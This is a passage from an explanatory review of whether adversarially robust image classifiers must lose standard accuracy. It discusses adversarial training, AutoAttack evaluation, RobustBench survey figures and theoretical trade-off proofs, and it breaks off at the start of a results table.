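# Whether adversarial robustness must cost predictive accuracy

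## What robustness and accuracy mean, and three forms of the claim

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but changes too slight for a person to notice can make them give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples, and a network adversarially robust if its answers stay the same under such changes. The most common way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which trains it on adversarial examples instead of the original pictures. Networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

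A well-known example comes from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compares two networks. The normally trained network classified 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but only 0.8% when an attacker could shift every pixel value by a small amount. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 45.8% under attack. Adversarial training therefore raised accuracy under attack by 45 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 7.9 points. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) had already reported every accuracy figure here except the 0.8%, along with the adversarial training method.

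These numbers are now out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 robust models, and the most robust one on CIFAR-10 reaches 93.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack.

### Accuracy, norms and budgets

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right; many papers write "clean" or "natural" accuracy for the same thing. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attack may alter each input within a stated limit. For a classifier f, an input x with label y, and an alteration δ added to x, the two are

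$$\text{Acc}_{\text{std}}=\Pr[f(x)=y],\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{rob}}=\Pr[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\ \delta\ \text{ with }\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon].$$

Robust accuracy requires a correct answer "for every" permitted alteration, so a single successful alteration makes the picture count as an error. Leaving the picture unchanged (δ = 0) is also permitted, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Equal scores on the two measures don't by themselves show that a classifier is good. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything scores 10% on both measures on CIFAR-10, and Mądry and colleagues saw small networks come close to this, always predicting one fixed class, when they trained them against a strong attack.

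The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the size of an alteration. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Image files store each value as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale that range to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move all the values at once, each up or down by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ2 budget for the same pictures is 0.5. The attacker can use it all to move one value by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by about 2.3 steps.

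Large budgets make the problem meaningless. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each value by more than half the range can turn any picture a uniform grey, so no classifier could recover its label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which has a public leaderboard of robust image models, uses budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 for the CIFAR benchmarks and 4/255 for ImageNet. These come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues also grant that resistance to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in a wider sense. A slightly rotated picture can lie far outside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, though any person would still read it correctly.

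Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, with fewer examples of each. The version of ImageNet that nearly all this research uses has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

A robust model's accuracy loss is the standard accuracy of a normally trained reference model minus its own, so it depends heavily on the reference. For example, the 93.6% model in Bunzel's survey loses 1.6 points compared with the 95.2% network from 2017, and 5.9 points compared with the best CIFAR-10 classifier of any kind, which reaches 99.5%. The smaller figure understates the loss because the robust model is much larger and newer than the 2017 network. The larger figure mixes the effect of robust training with differences in architecture. The best reference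 would be a normally trained network with the same architecture and data, but often nobody has published one. Bunzel found a direct architectural match for 90 of the 186 models and used a related architecture for 94 more.

### The two training objectives

To train a network is to adjust its weights, θ, until some loss is small. The usual loss L for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Standard training minimises the average loss over the n training examples:

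$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i,y_i).$$

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, puts a maximum inside the average:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

Because δ = 0 lies within the budget, the worst-case loss on a picture is at least as large as the ordinary loss. A network that drove the worst-case loss to zero would therefore drive the ordinary loss to zero as well. On the training examples, the two objectives conflict only when the network cannot fit everything, so that a lower worst-case loss on some pictures comes with a higher ordinary loss on others. This guarantee does not extend to new pictures, since a network can fit its altered training pictures perfectly and still do worse on unaltered test pictures.

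Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, the procedure starts at a random point within the budget, so within 8 steps of the original in every pixel value. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Every value moves by 2 in the harmful direction; only the sign of the gradient matters, not its size. Any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original goes back to the limit, and this is the projection. In symbols,

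$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection. After seven rounds the altered picture replaces the original, and an ordinary weight update follows, which is the outer minimisation. When the same picture comes up again the search begins afresh, from another random point and against a network that has meanwhile changed. Seven extra gradient computations for each weight update are the main reason why adversarial training is slow.

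The method could fail if the search stopped at a poor local maximum. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on a handful of pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. The method could also fail if the weight update pointed the wrong way, since the update treats the altered picture as fixed although the worst alteration depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem rules this out when the search finds an exact maximum and the loss function is continuously differentiable. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but in practice the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

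### Why researchers measure with AutoAttack

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may cause the network to misclassify more images. The 2017 network scored 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Computing the exact robust accuracy is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

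Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of the overestimation to two weaknesses of PGD. The first is its fixed step size, because the result depends heavily on the value the tester picks. The second is the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0, so the attack can't tell how to change the picture, even if the picture would be easy to break. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that stays the same when the network's output scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and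 uses no gradients. The network fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Retesting 49 published models with AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of 13 by more than ten points. The public version of the Mądry network fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Other models fell much further. One CIFAR-10 model had 92.82% standard accuracy and a reported robust accuracy of 66.9%, which would have suggested that robustness requires little loss of standard accuracy, but AutoAttack lowered the robust figure to 26.93%. Another, with 93.52% standard accuracy, fell from 31.4% to zero. Because a weak attack can overstate robustness, a claim that a model became robust with little loss of accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to test it.

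Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Croce and colleagues exclude some kinds of model from their leaderboard because standard attacks are unreliable on them, such as networks with random components. They also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence.

### Distillation, transfer and sample efficiency

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to copy the outputs of another trained network, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that even the small probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a much smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. An ordinary label gives only the correct class, while the teacher's full list of probabilities, called soft labels,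 also reflects these resemblances. To increase the small probabilities, they divide the network's scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. Hypothetical scores of 8, 4 and 0 for car, truck and carrot give 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03% at temperature 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 4. In the simplest version, the student learns by minimising the average divergence between its softened probabilities and the teacher's. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, used robust teachers and found that a student can inherit much of their robustness even if it sees only unaltered pictures.

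Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one task, often ImageNet, for another. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tested two forms of it. In fixed-feature transfer, the pretrained network stays frozen, and a simple classifier learns the new labels using the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer as features. This tests the pretrained features as they are. In full-network transfer, training on the new task starts from the pretrained weights and changes all of them. This takes more computation and is often more accurate, but it can also overwrite what robust pretraining contributed.

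Sample efficiency is the accuracy a method reaches with a given number of labelled examples, or the number it needs for a given accuracy. In a speech recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, a network trained with ordinary labels on 3% of the data classified 44.5% of short stretches of sound correctly. With soft labels on the same 3%, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% that ordinary training achieved on all the data. The soft labels, however, came from a model trained on all the data, so the other 97% still had to be labelled. Similarly, when a method starts from a robust teacher or a robust pretrained network, any labelled examples used to train that starting model count towards the total.

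### Existence, same-task and by-product claims

The existence claim is that for a given kind of data and a given budget, some classifier is both accurate and robust. The claim is about the data, so it can be true even if that classifier is hard to find. A single example confirms it up to the level the example reaches. A network with 93.6% standard and 75.28% robust accuracy proves that one classifier can reach both figures, but doesn't settle whether higher ones are possible. Raghunathan and colleagues offer people as the example, since alterations too small to notice don't make a human observer less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already questioned this appeal to human vision. On certain benchmarks people score below the best networks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore, so the human example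 leaves it uncertain whether a robust classifier could gain the last few points of accuracy. Refuting the existence claim requires a proof that no classifier is both accurate and robust enough. Tsipras and colleagues gave such a proof for an artificial distribution of data, which need not resemble photographs. Repeated failure to train a good enough network doesn't refute the claim, because the fault may lie in the training.

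The same-task claim is that training can reach such a classifier without losing accuracy on its own task. To confirm it, a network would have to withstand strong attacks and match the standard accuracy of a normally trained network with the same architecture and the same data. Robust self-training, for example, gives the robust network extra unlabelled pictures, with labels supplied by a normally trained network, so the result should be compared with a standard network that has also learned from those pictures. If the existence claim is false for some data and budget, the same-task claim is false there too. Otherwise, an accuracy gap that persists across methods, network sizes and amounts of data makes the claim less likely but cannot disprove it, while a shrinking gap supports it. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 narrows as the number of labelled examples grows and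 suggested that it could disappear with unlimited data, though that is an extrapolation.

The by-product claim is that robustness methods raise accuracy on other tasks, or with fewer labels. A fair test compares two runs that differ only in the robust ingredient, with the same labelled examples and equal tuning. A repeatable gain confirms the claim for the tasks tested, and a gain that vanishes under equal tuning counts against it. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise standard accuracy even on the same task when the training set is small, most clearly for handwritten digits. With the full training sets, it lowers standard accuracy. The gain with small training sets supports the by-product claim, but it is weak evidence for the same-task claim, since anyone who has the full set can train a better standard network on it.

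Robust training can raise accuracy on a new task while greatly lowering it on the original one. Salman and colleagues trained one architecture both normally and robustly, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 for the robust version. Robust training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10 from 96.08% to 97.27%. CIFAR-10 has different pictures and only ten broad classes, so a network can do well on it after losing the fine detail needed to tell dog breeds apart, as ImageNet requires. That loss would not show up in the transfer score, but someone who needs an ImageNet classifier would still get about 17 more wrong answers per hundred images from the robust network.

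## How much accuracy robust models lose in practice

The RobustBench leaderboard lists the standard and robust accuracy of every model on it, but not the accuracy that normal training would have reached. If a robust network has 84% standard accuracy, readers can't tell whether making it robust lowered that accuracy by two points or ten. Bunzel supplied the missing comparison by measuring all 186 robust models in four of the leaderboard's categories against several references.

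Three of the references come from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results. They are the best standard accuracy on the benchmark, the median, and the median of the ten best. A fourth, the year-matched reference, is the best accuracy published by the year the robust model appeared. The last, the architecture-matched reference, is the accuracy of a normally trained network with the same design or, if none was available, a related one.

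The table gives the average losses in percentage points. Bunzel writes the same differences with a minus sign.

| Benchmark and budget | Models | Mean standard / robust accuracy | Loss against best | Loss against median | Loss against same or related architecture | Loss against same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% / 53.44% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
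| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% / 76.36% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% / 32.12% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% / 46.69% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The average robust model is less accurate than every reference on every benchmark. The year-matched losses differ from the losses against the best model by at most about 0.1 points, because normal networks had nearly reached their present top scores by 2020 on the CIFAR benchmarks and by 2022 on ImageNet. Bunzel writes in a figure caption that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% standard accuracy, but this contradicts the average of 87.49% in the paper's table.

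These averages cover models that differ widely in robustness. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have robust accuracy below 2%, so their losses in standard accuracy don't come with any real protection. One of them, a ResNet-18 with 90.84% standard and 1.35% robust accuracy, has the smallest loss among the exact architecture matches, 2.18 points. A WideResNet-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the usual width) provides a more useful low figure. It has 93.69% standard and 63.89% robust accuracy, a loss of 2.31 points against Bunzel's reference of 96.0% for that architecture.

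The leaderboard also shows standard and robust accuracy rising together. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% standard accuracy, about six points above the average for all 98 models. But the leading models are mostly larger and trained on many more images, so this doesn't mean that robustness comes without a loss of accuracy.

### Choosing a fair reference

Comparing robust models with the best normal model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness. On ImageNet, the best normal model is CoCa, which reached 91.0% after pretraining on huge sets of captioned pictures, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data. Bunzel repeated the comparison using only normal models that Papers with Code labels as trained without extra data, but the best ImageNet score stayed at 91.0%. Bunzel warns that this label is imperfect. Comparing models with the same architecture instead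 removes about half of the 17.88-point ImageNet loss.

Matching by architecture is also inexact, because about half of the matches use only a related architecture. Many robust models are WideResNet-70-16 networks, for which Bunzel found no published normal accuracy. The reference is instead the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10, below the 96.0% of WideResNet-28-10. A normally trained WideResNet-70-16 could well beat both, which would mean the matched losses are too small. Even the "same architecture" matches are sometimes inexact, because Bunzel matched modified designs to the closest standard version.

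The matched average loss on CIFAR-100, 17.47 points, is probably too large, because Bunzel seems to have compared some models with a CIFAR-10 score. Bunzel reports a loss of 20.21 points for a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% standard accuracy, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is exactly the CIFAR-10 score of WideResNet-40-8. The largest matched loss on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, implies the same reference when added to the 60.86% that RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table lists for another WideResNet-70-16. The CIFAR-100 reference for WideResNet-28-10 is only 80.75%. Using that value for the affected models lowers the average loss to about 14 or 15 points, close to the 13.96 for exact matches, so around 14 points is a better estimate than 17.

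Bunzel counts only two robust models that beat their matched reference, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and the other by 0.39 on ImageNet. The first is a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.74% standard and 82.32% robust accuracy, according to a copy of the leaderboard's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. It was trained on extra data, and its reference is again the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Two more models on the same benchmark beat that reference, with 95.54% and 95.51%, so Bunzel's count is too low. None of the nine exact matches beats its reference, and the best of them loses 0.84 points. Bunzel doesn't name the ImageNet model. The ImageNet references from the torchvision software library use the original weights, and better training recipes have since produced more accurate ones. A newer recipe could easily account for a lead of 0.39 points.

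Extra training data can mask part of the accuracy loss. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget used additional data by RobustBench's definition, which excludes generated images. The ten leading models each used 20 to 300 million generated images. The matched reference models used neither. If the extra images would also have improved a standard network, the true loss is larger than the measured one.

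Some of the smallest losses come from systems that combine a robust network with a normally trained one. One such system has 95.23% standard and 68.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its matched loss is only 0.11 points, but that is measured against a single WideResNet-40-8, while the system contains a ResNet-152 and a WideResNet-70-16. Bunzel attributes this result to MixedNUTS, but RobustBench lists it under a related method, Adaptive Smoothing.

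### How the loss depends on the budget and the benchmark

Models with the same architecture can still be trained differently. Bunzel's comparison uses a reference accuracy of 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench lists a normally trained network with the same architecture at 94.78%. This 1.2-point difference is about a third of the average accuracy loss between matched models under the ℓ2 budget.

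Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, avoided this problem by training the same architectures with one recipe and changing only the ℓ∞ budget, from zero (normal training) to 8/255. Besides the CIFAR benchmarks, they used Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table shows the standard accuracy of their normally trained WideResNet-28-10 and how many points lower each robust version scores.

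| Benchmark | Normal training | Loss at 1/255 | Loss at 2/255 | Loss at 4/255 | Loss at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.37% | 0.70 | 2.15 | 4.46 | 8.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.38% | 3.84 | 6.95 | 11.20 | 18.14 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 69.84% | 0.76 | 2.34 | 5.41 | 10.02 |

The loss grows with the budget on all three benchmarks, and on CIFAR-10 it roughly doubles each time the budget doubles from 2/255 upwards. Training with a small budget sacrifices little accuracy but gives little protection. The CIFAR-10 network trained at 1/255 classified 88.55% of pictures correctly under attacks of that size but only 14.12% under attacks of 8/255, compared with 45.09% for the network trained at 8/255. Hou and Liu used twenty steps of PGD for these tests, so AutoAttack would probably give lower robust accuracies. The losses in the table are measured on unaltered pictures, so they don't depend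 on the attack used for testing.

Network size also matters. On CIFAR-10, the smaller ResNet-18 lost 2.00 points at 1/255 and 11.02 at 8/255, more than the WideResNet at both budgets. But on Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost 8.90 points at 8/255, slightly less than the WideResNet.

The number of classes alone can't explain why robust models lose more accuracy on some datasets than on others. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and robust models lose about twice as many points on it. But Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and a much smaller loss at every budget. Full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, also has a smaller average loss in Bunzel's data, though its budget is only half as large.

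The datasets also rank differently when the loss is measured as a relative increase in errors. At 8/255, the error rate of Hou and Liu's WideResNet nearly triples on CIFAR-10, from 4.63% to 13.60%. It rises from 21.62% to 39.76% on CIFAR-100, which is less than double, and by a third on Tiny-ImageNet, from 30.16% to 40.18%. CIFAR-10 has the smallest loss in percentage points but the largest relative increase, because the normal network makes so few errors on it.

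Hou and Liu also built a network that receives the expected attack budget as an additional input. Its WideResNet version reached 94.56% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, less than a percentage point below normal training, and 46.63% under attacks of 8/255. The two scores come from different settings of that input, so they don't show that one fixed classifier can achieve both. To get them, a user would have to know beforehand whether to expect an attack and how strong it would be.

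### Change over time and the strongest recent models

The accuracy gap between robust models and the best normal model has narrowed since 2020, but not steadily. The only robust CIFAR-10 model from 2018 is the network by Mądry and colleagues, with 87.14% standard accuracy, 6.4 points below the best normal model of that year. Normal networks then improved quickly, and by 2020 the average robust model trailed the best normal one by 14.9 points. The gap fell to 6.3 points in 2023 and rose to 8.1 in 2024. On ImageNet, it shrank from about 30 points in 2020 to 13.7 in 2024.

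The recent gains on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on additional training data. The average for 2023 covers just four models in RobustBench's table, all trained with at least ten million generated images. Of the ten models from 2024, seven used generated images and averaged 93.7% standard accuracy. The other three used no additional images and averaged 86.0%, slightly less than the 2018 network, but their robust accuracy was 57% to 58%, compared with 44% in 2018.

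The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison on each of the four benchmarks uses MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after robust training. The comparison takes its robust accuracies from AutoAttack, but stronger attacks designed for MeanSparse reduce its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget from 75.28% to 73.10%. A WideResNet-94-16 without the operator therefore ranks first on RobustBench, with 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. MeanSparse also drops to second place on the other two CIFAR benchmarks, behind WideResNet-70-16 networks with 95.54% standard and 84.97% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 budget, and 75.22% standard and 42.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The new leaders' standard accuracies are within 0.1 points of those of the MeanSparse models, so the change of order barely affects the estimated losses.

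The newest models in Bunzel's survey date from 2024, and Wu, Song and colleagues reported stronger results in 2025 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They trained their largest version, ViT-L/2, on the original pictures and 50 million generated ones. The table compares it with the MeanSparse models. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy, with the lower robust accuracy under a stronger attack in brackets.

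| Benchmark and budget | Most robust model in Bunzel's survey | ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60% / 75.28% (73.10%) | 95.76% / 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% / 87.28% (84.33%) | 97.00% / 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% / 44.78% (42.25%) | 82.45% / 44.07% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% / 62.12% | not tested |

On all three CIFAR benchmarks, the transformer has higher standard accuracy than the MeanSparse model. It also has higher robust accuracy when MeanSparse is scored under the stronger attacks, although the transformer's own robust accuracies come from AutoAttack alone. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, its standard accuracy is 95.76%, above the 95.2% of the normally trained network from 2017, and its robust accuracy is about 75%. Having both in a single classifier strengthens the existence claim.

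Testing the same-task claim requires the accuracy of a ViT-L/2 trained normally on the same images, which Wu and colleagues do not give. The older WideResNet-28-10 references are a poor substitute because the transformer is a much larger network with far more training data. It scores 0.24 points below the WideResNet reference on CIFAR-10 and 1.70 points above it on CIFAR-100. The best normally trained models in Bunzel's survey reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100. Unless a normally trained ViT-L/2 would beat those records, robustness lowers the transformer's accuracy by at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 on CIFAR-100.

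## Arguments that the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable in an artificial problem with two classes, whatever the classifier's design or training.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

In their construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers, or features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases},\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

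The first feature is strong and equals the label with probability p. Each of the other features is weak and follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η for one class and −η for the other.

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the mean at 0.03 times the label. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

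An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can change the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 by shifting it against the label. The sign of their average then matches the label only about 0.1% of the time. The attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is either 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

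A cleverer combination of the features might be expected to get the best of both, but Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit. If a classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 1 − β, then for any ℓ∞ budget of 2η or more

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{rob}}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\beta .$$

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy (β = 0.01) therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% standard accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves. The paper gives the first two limits in a footnote.

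The reason for the factor of 19 is that the attack makes two different situations look identical. Suppose the strong feature is +1 while the weak features look like those of class −1. Without an attack, this happens when the strong feature is wrong, which is the case for 5% of inputs, and the right answer is −1. Under attack, it happens whenever the strong feature is right, which is the case for 95% of inputs, and the right answer is +1. The classifier can't tell the two apart. If it sides with the weak features in a share s of such conflicts, and is always right when all the features agree, then

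$$\text{Acc}_{\text{std}}=0.95+0.05\,s,\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{rob}}\le 0.95\,(1-s).$$

Each point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. At s = 0.8, standard accuracy is 99% and robust accuracy is 19%. A classifier that sometimes errs when the features agree does no better.

This proof holds for any form of classifier and any amount of training data. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, too narrowly describe the result as one about linear classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues assume a linear classifier only in a second theorem, about what training finds. If the weak features are slightly more informative (η of at least 4/√d) and p is at most 0.975, standard training of a linear classifier leads to more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training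 leads to an accuracy of p on both measures.

Bunzel makes the opposite error, citing the paper as showing that the trade-off is inherent rather than a product of poor training. The theorem proves this only for the artificial distribution. For real images, Tsipras and colleagues claim only that the trade-off may be inherent, and they acknowledge that their construction implicitly assumes that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. If p were 1, the strong feature alone would give 100% standard and robust accuracy, even though the weak features would be just as informative and fragile. The loss in the construction is roughly 1 − p, the error rate of the best robust feature, and nobody knows that rate for photographs.

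### Whether the attack changes the true label

Robustness is desirable only if the altered input still belongs to its original class. In the construction this is true by definition, because the label is drawn first and the attacker can't change it. But an attacked input from class +1 can have a correct strong feature and weak features that average −0.03. Among unaltered inputs with these values, members of class −1 outnumber those of class +1 by about 3.5 million to one, so anyone who knew the distribution and saw only the altered input would assign it to class −1. The budget of 2η is exactly enough to give the weak features of one class the distribution of the other's.

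The result depends heavily on the size of the attacker's budget. If the budget is halved to η, the attacker can bring the mean of the weak features to zero but not past it. The table compares three classifiers under this smaller budget, again with p = 0.95 and η = 0.03. The third classifier uses the strong feature unless the average of the weak features contradicts it by more than two standard deviations.

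| Classifier | Unaltered inputs | Budget η | Budget 2η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Strong feature, unless the average strongly contradicts it | 99.2% | 93.0% | 15.1% |

At a budget of 2η, the third classifier performs exactly as well as the theorem allows. At half that budget, its robust accuracy is two points lower than that of the strong feature alone, but its standard accuracy is more than four points higher. The conflict is therefore mild at the smaller budget, and it becomes severe only when the attacker can make an input typical of the other class.

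Morris and colleagues reach a compatible result for small perturbation budgets ε. They compare the decision boundary of the most robust classifier with that of the most accurate one (the Bayes classifier), without restricting the form of either. The distance between the two boundaries shrinks to zero as ε does. It is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if that boundary may have corners.

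This doesn't contradict the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, because the distance between boundaries is different from the share of wrong answers. Where two classes lie very close together, a small shift in the boundary can still change the answer for many inputs. The theorem's construction also falls outside Morris and colleagues' conditions, because its strong feature takes only two values and so has no continuous density.

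Their bounds give little practical reassurance for images either. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The version for finite training sets needs at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples, a number with more than 6,900 digits for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

For photographs, the usual budgets are small enough that a person still sees the original class. Tsipras and colleagues used much larger budgets to produce visible changes, such as an ℓ∞ budget of 0.125 on CIFAR-10, about four times the usual 8/255. They note that such budgets can change an image's true class, which would make training against them impossible. A loss of accuracy at those budgets would show only that the budgets were too large. The construction would also be a poor model of photographs if pictures of different classes lay much further apart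 than the attacker can move them.

### Evidence for fragile but useful patterns in real pictures

The argument applies to real images only if they contain similar weak features. Tsipras and colleagues looked for such features in handwritten digits, using a linear classifier trained to tell fives from sevens. Each pixel is a feature in this classifier, and under an ℓ∞ attack a pixel helps only if its average correlation with the label exceeds the most the attack can change it. Standard training gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a threshold. On the training images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. The published test results for the robust classifier contain an error, because they list a robust accuracy (74.65%) higher than the standard accuracy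 (70.05%), which is impossible.

Tsipras and colleagues also tested whether the loss on CIFAR-10 arises because adversarial training never uses unaltered pictures. At a budget of 8/255, they trained one network on attacked pictures only and another on an equal mix of attacked and ordinary ones. The mix raised standard accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. Most of the loss in standard accuracy remained, since the normally trained network reached 92.20%. Each point of standard accuracy gained came with a loss of about one point of robust accuracy, compared with 19 points in the construction, though neither network is necessarily the best possible. On handwritten digits, adversarial training with the smallest budgets did not lower standard accuracy, which was 99.36% and 99.41% for the two norms, against 99.31% for standard training.

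More direct evidence comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary data, and a useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse that correlation:

$$\mathbb E\,[\,y f(x)\,]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]<0.$$

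In the worked example above, an attack of 0.06 lowers the strong feature's correlation from 0.90 to 0.84, so that feature is robust. The same attack lowers each weak feature's correlation from 0.03 to −0.03.

To find out whether such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features were useful for predicting the label. They altered each picture slightly until a normally trained network assigned it to a different class they had chosen, then labeled it with that class. For example, they might label a picture "cat" even though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures in the usual way and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

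The experiment had two versions. In one, each picture was given a new class at random. In the other, the original class determined the new one, so that every dog was labeled a cat, for example. The second version is the harder test because it consistently pairs the visible content with a wrong class, and a network that learned to call dog shapes "cat" would get nearly every real dog wrong.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
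|---|---|---|
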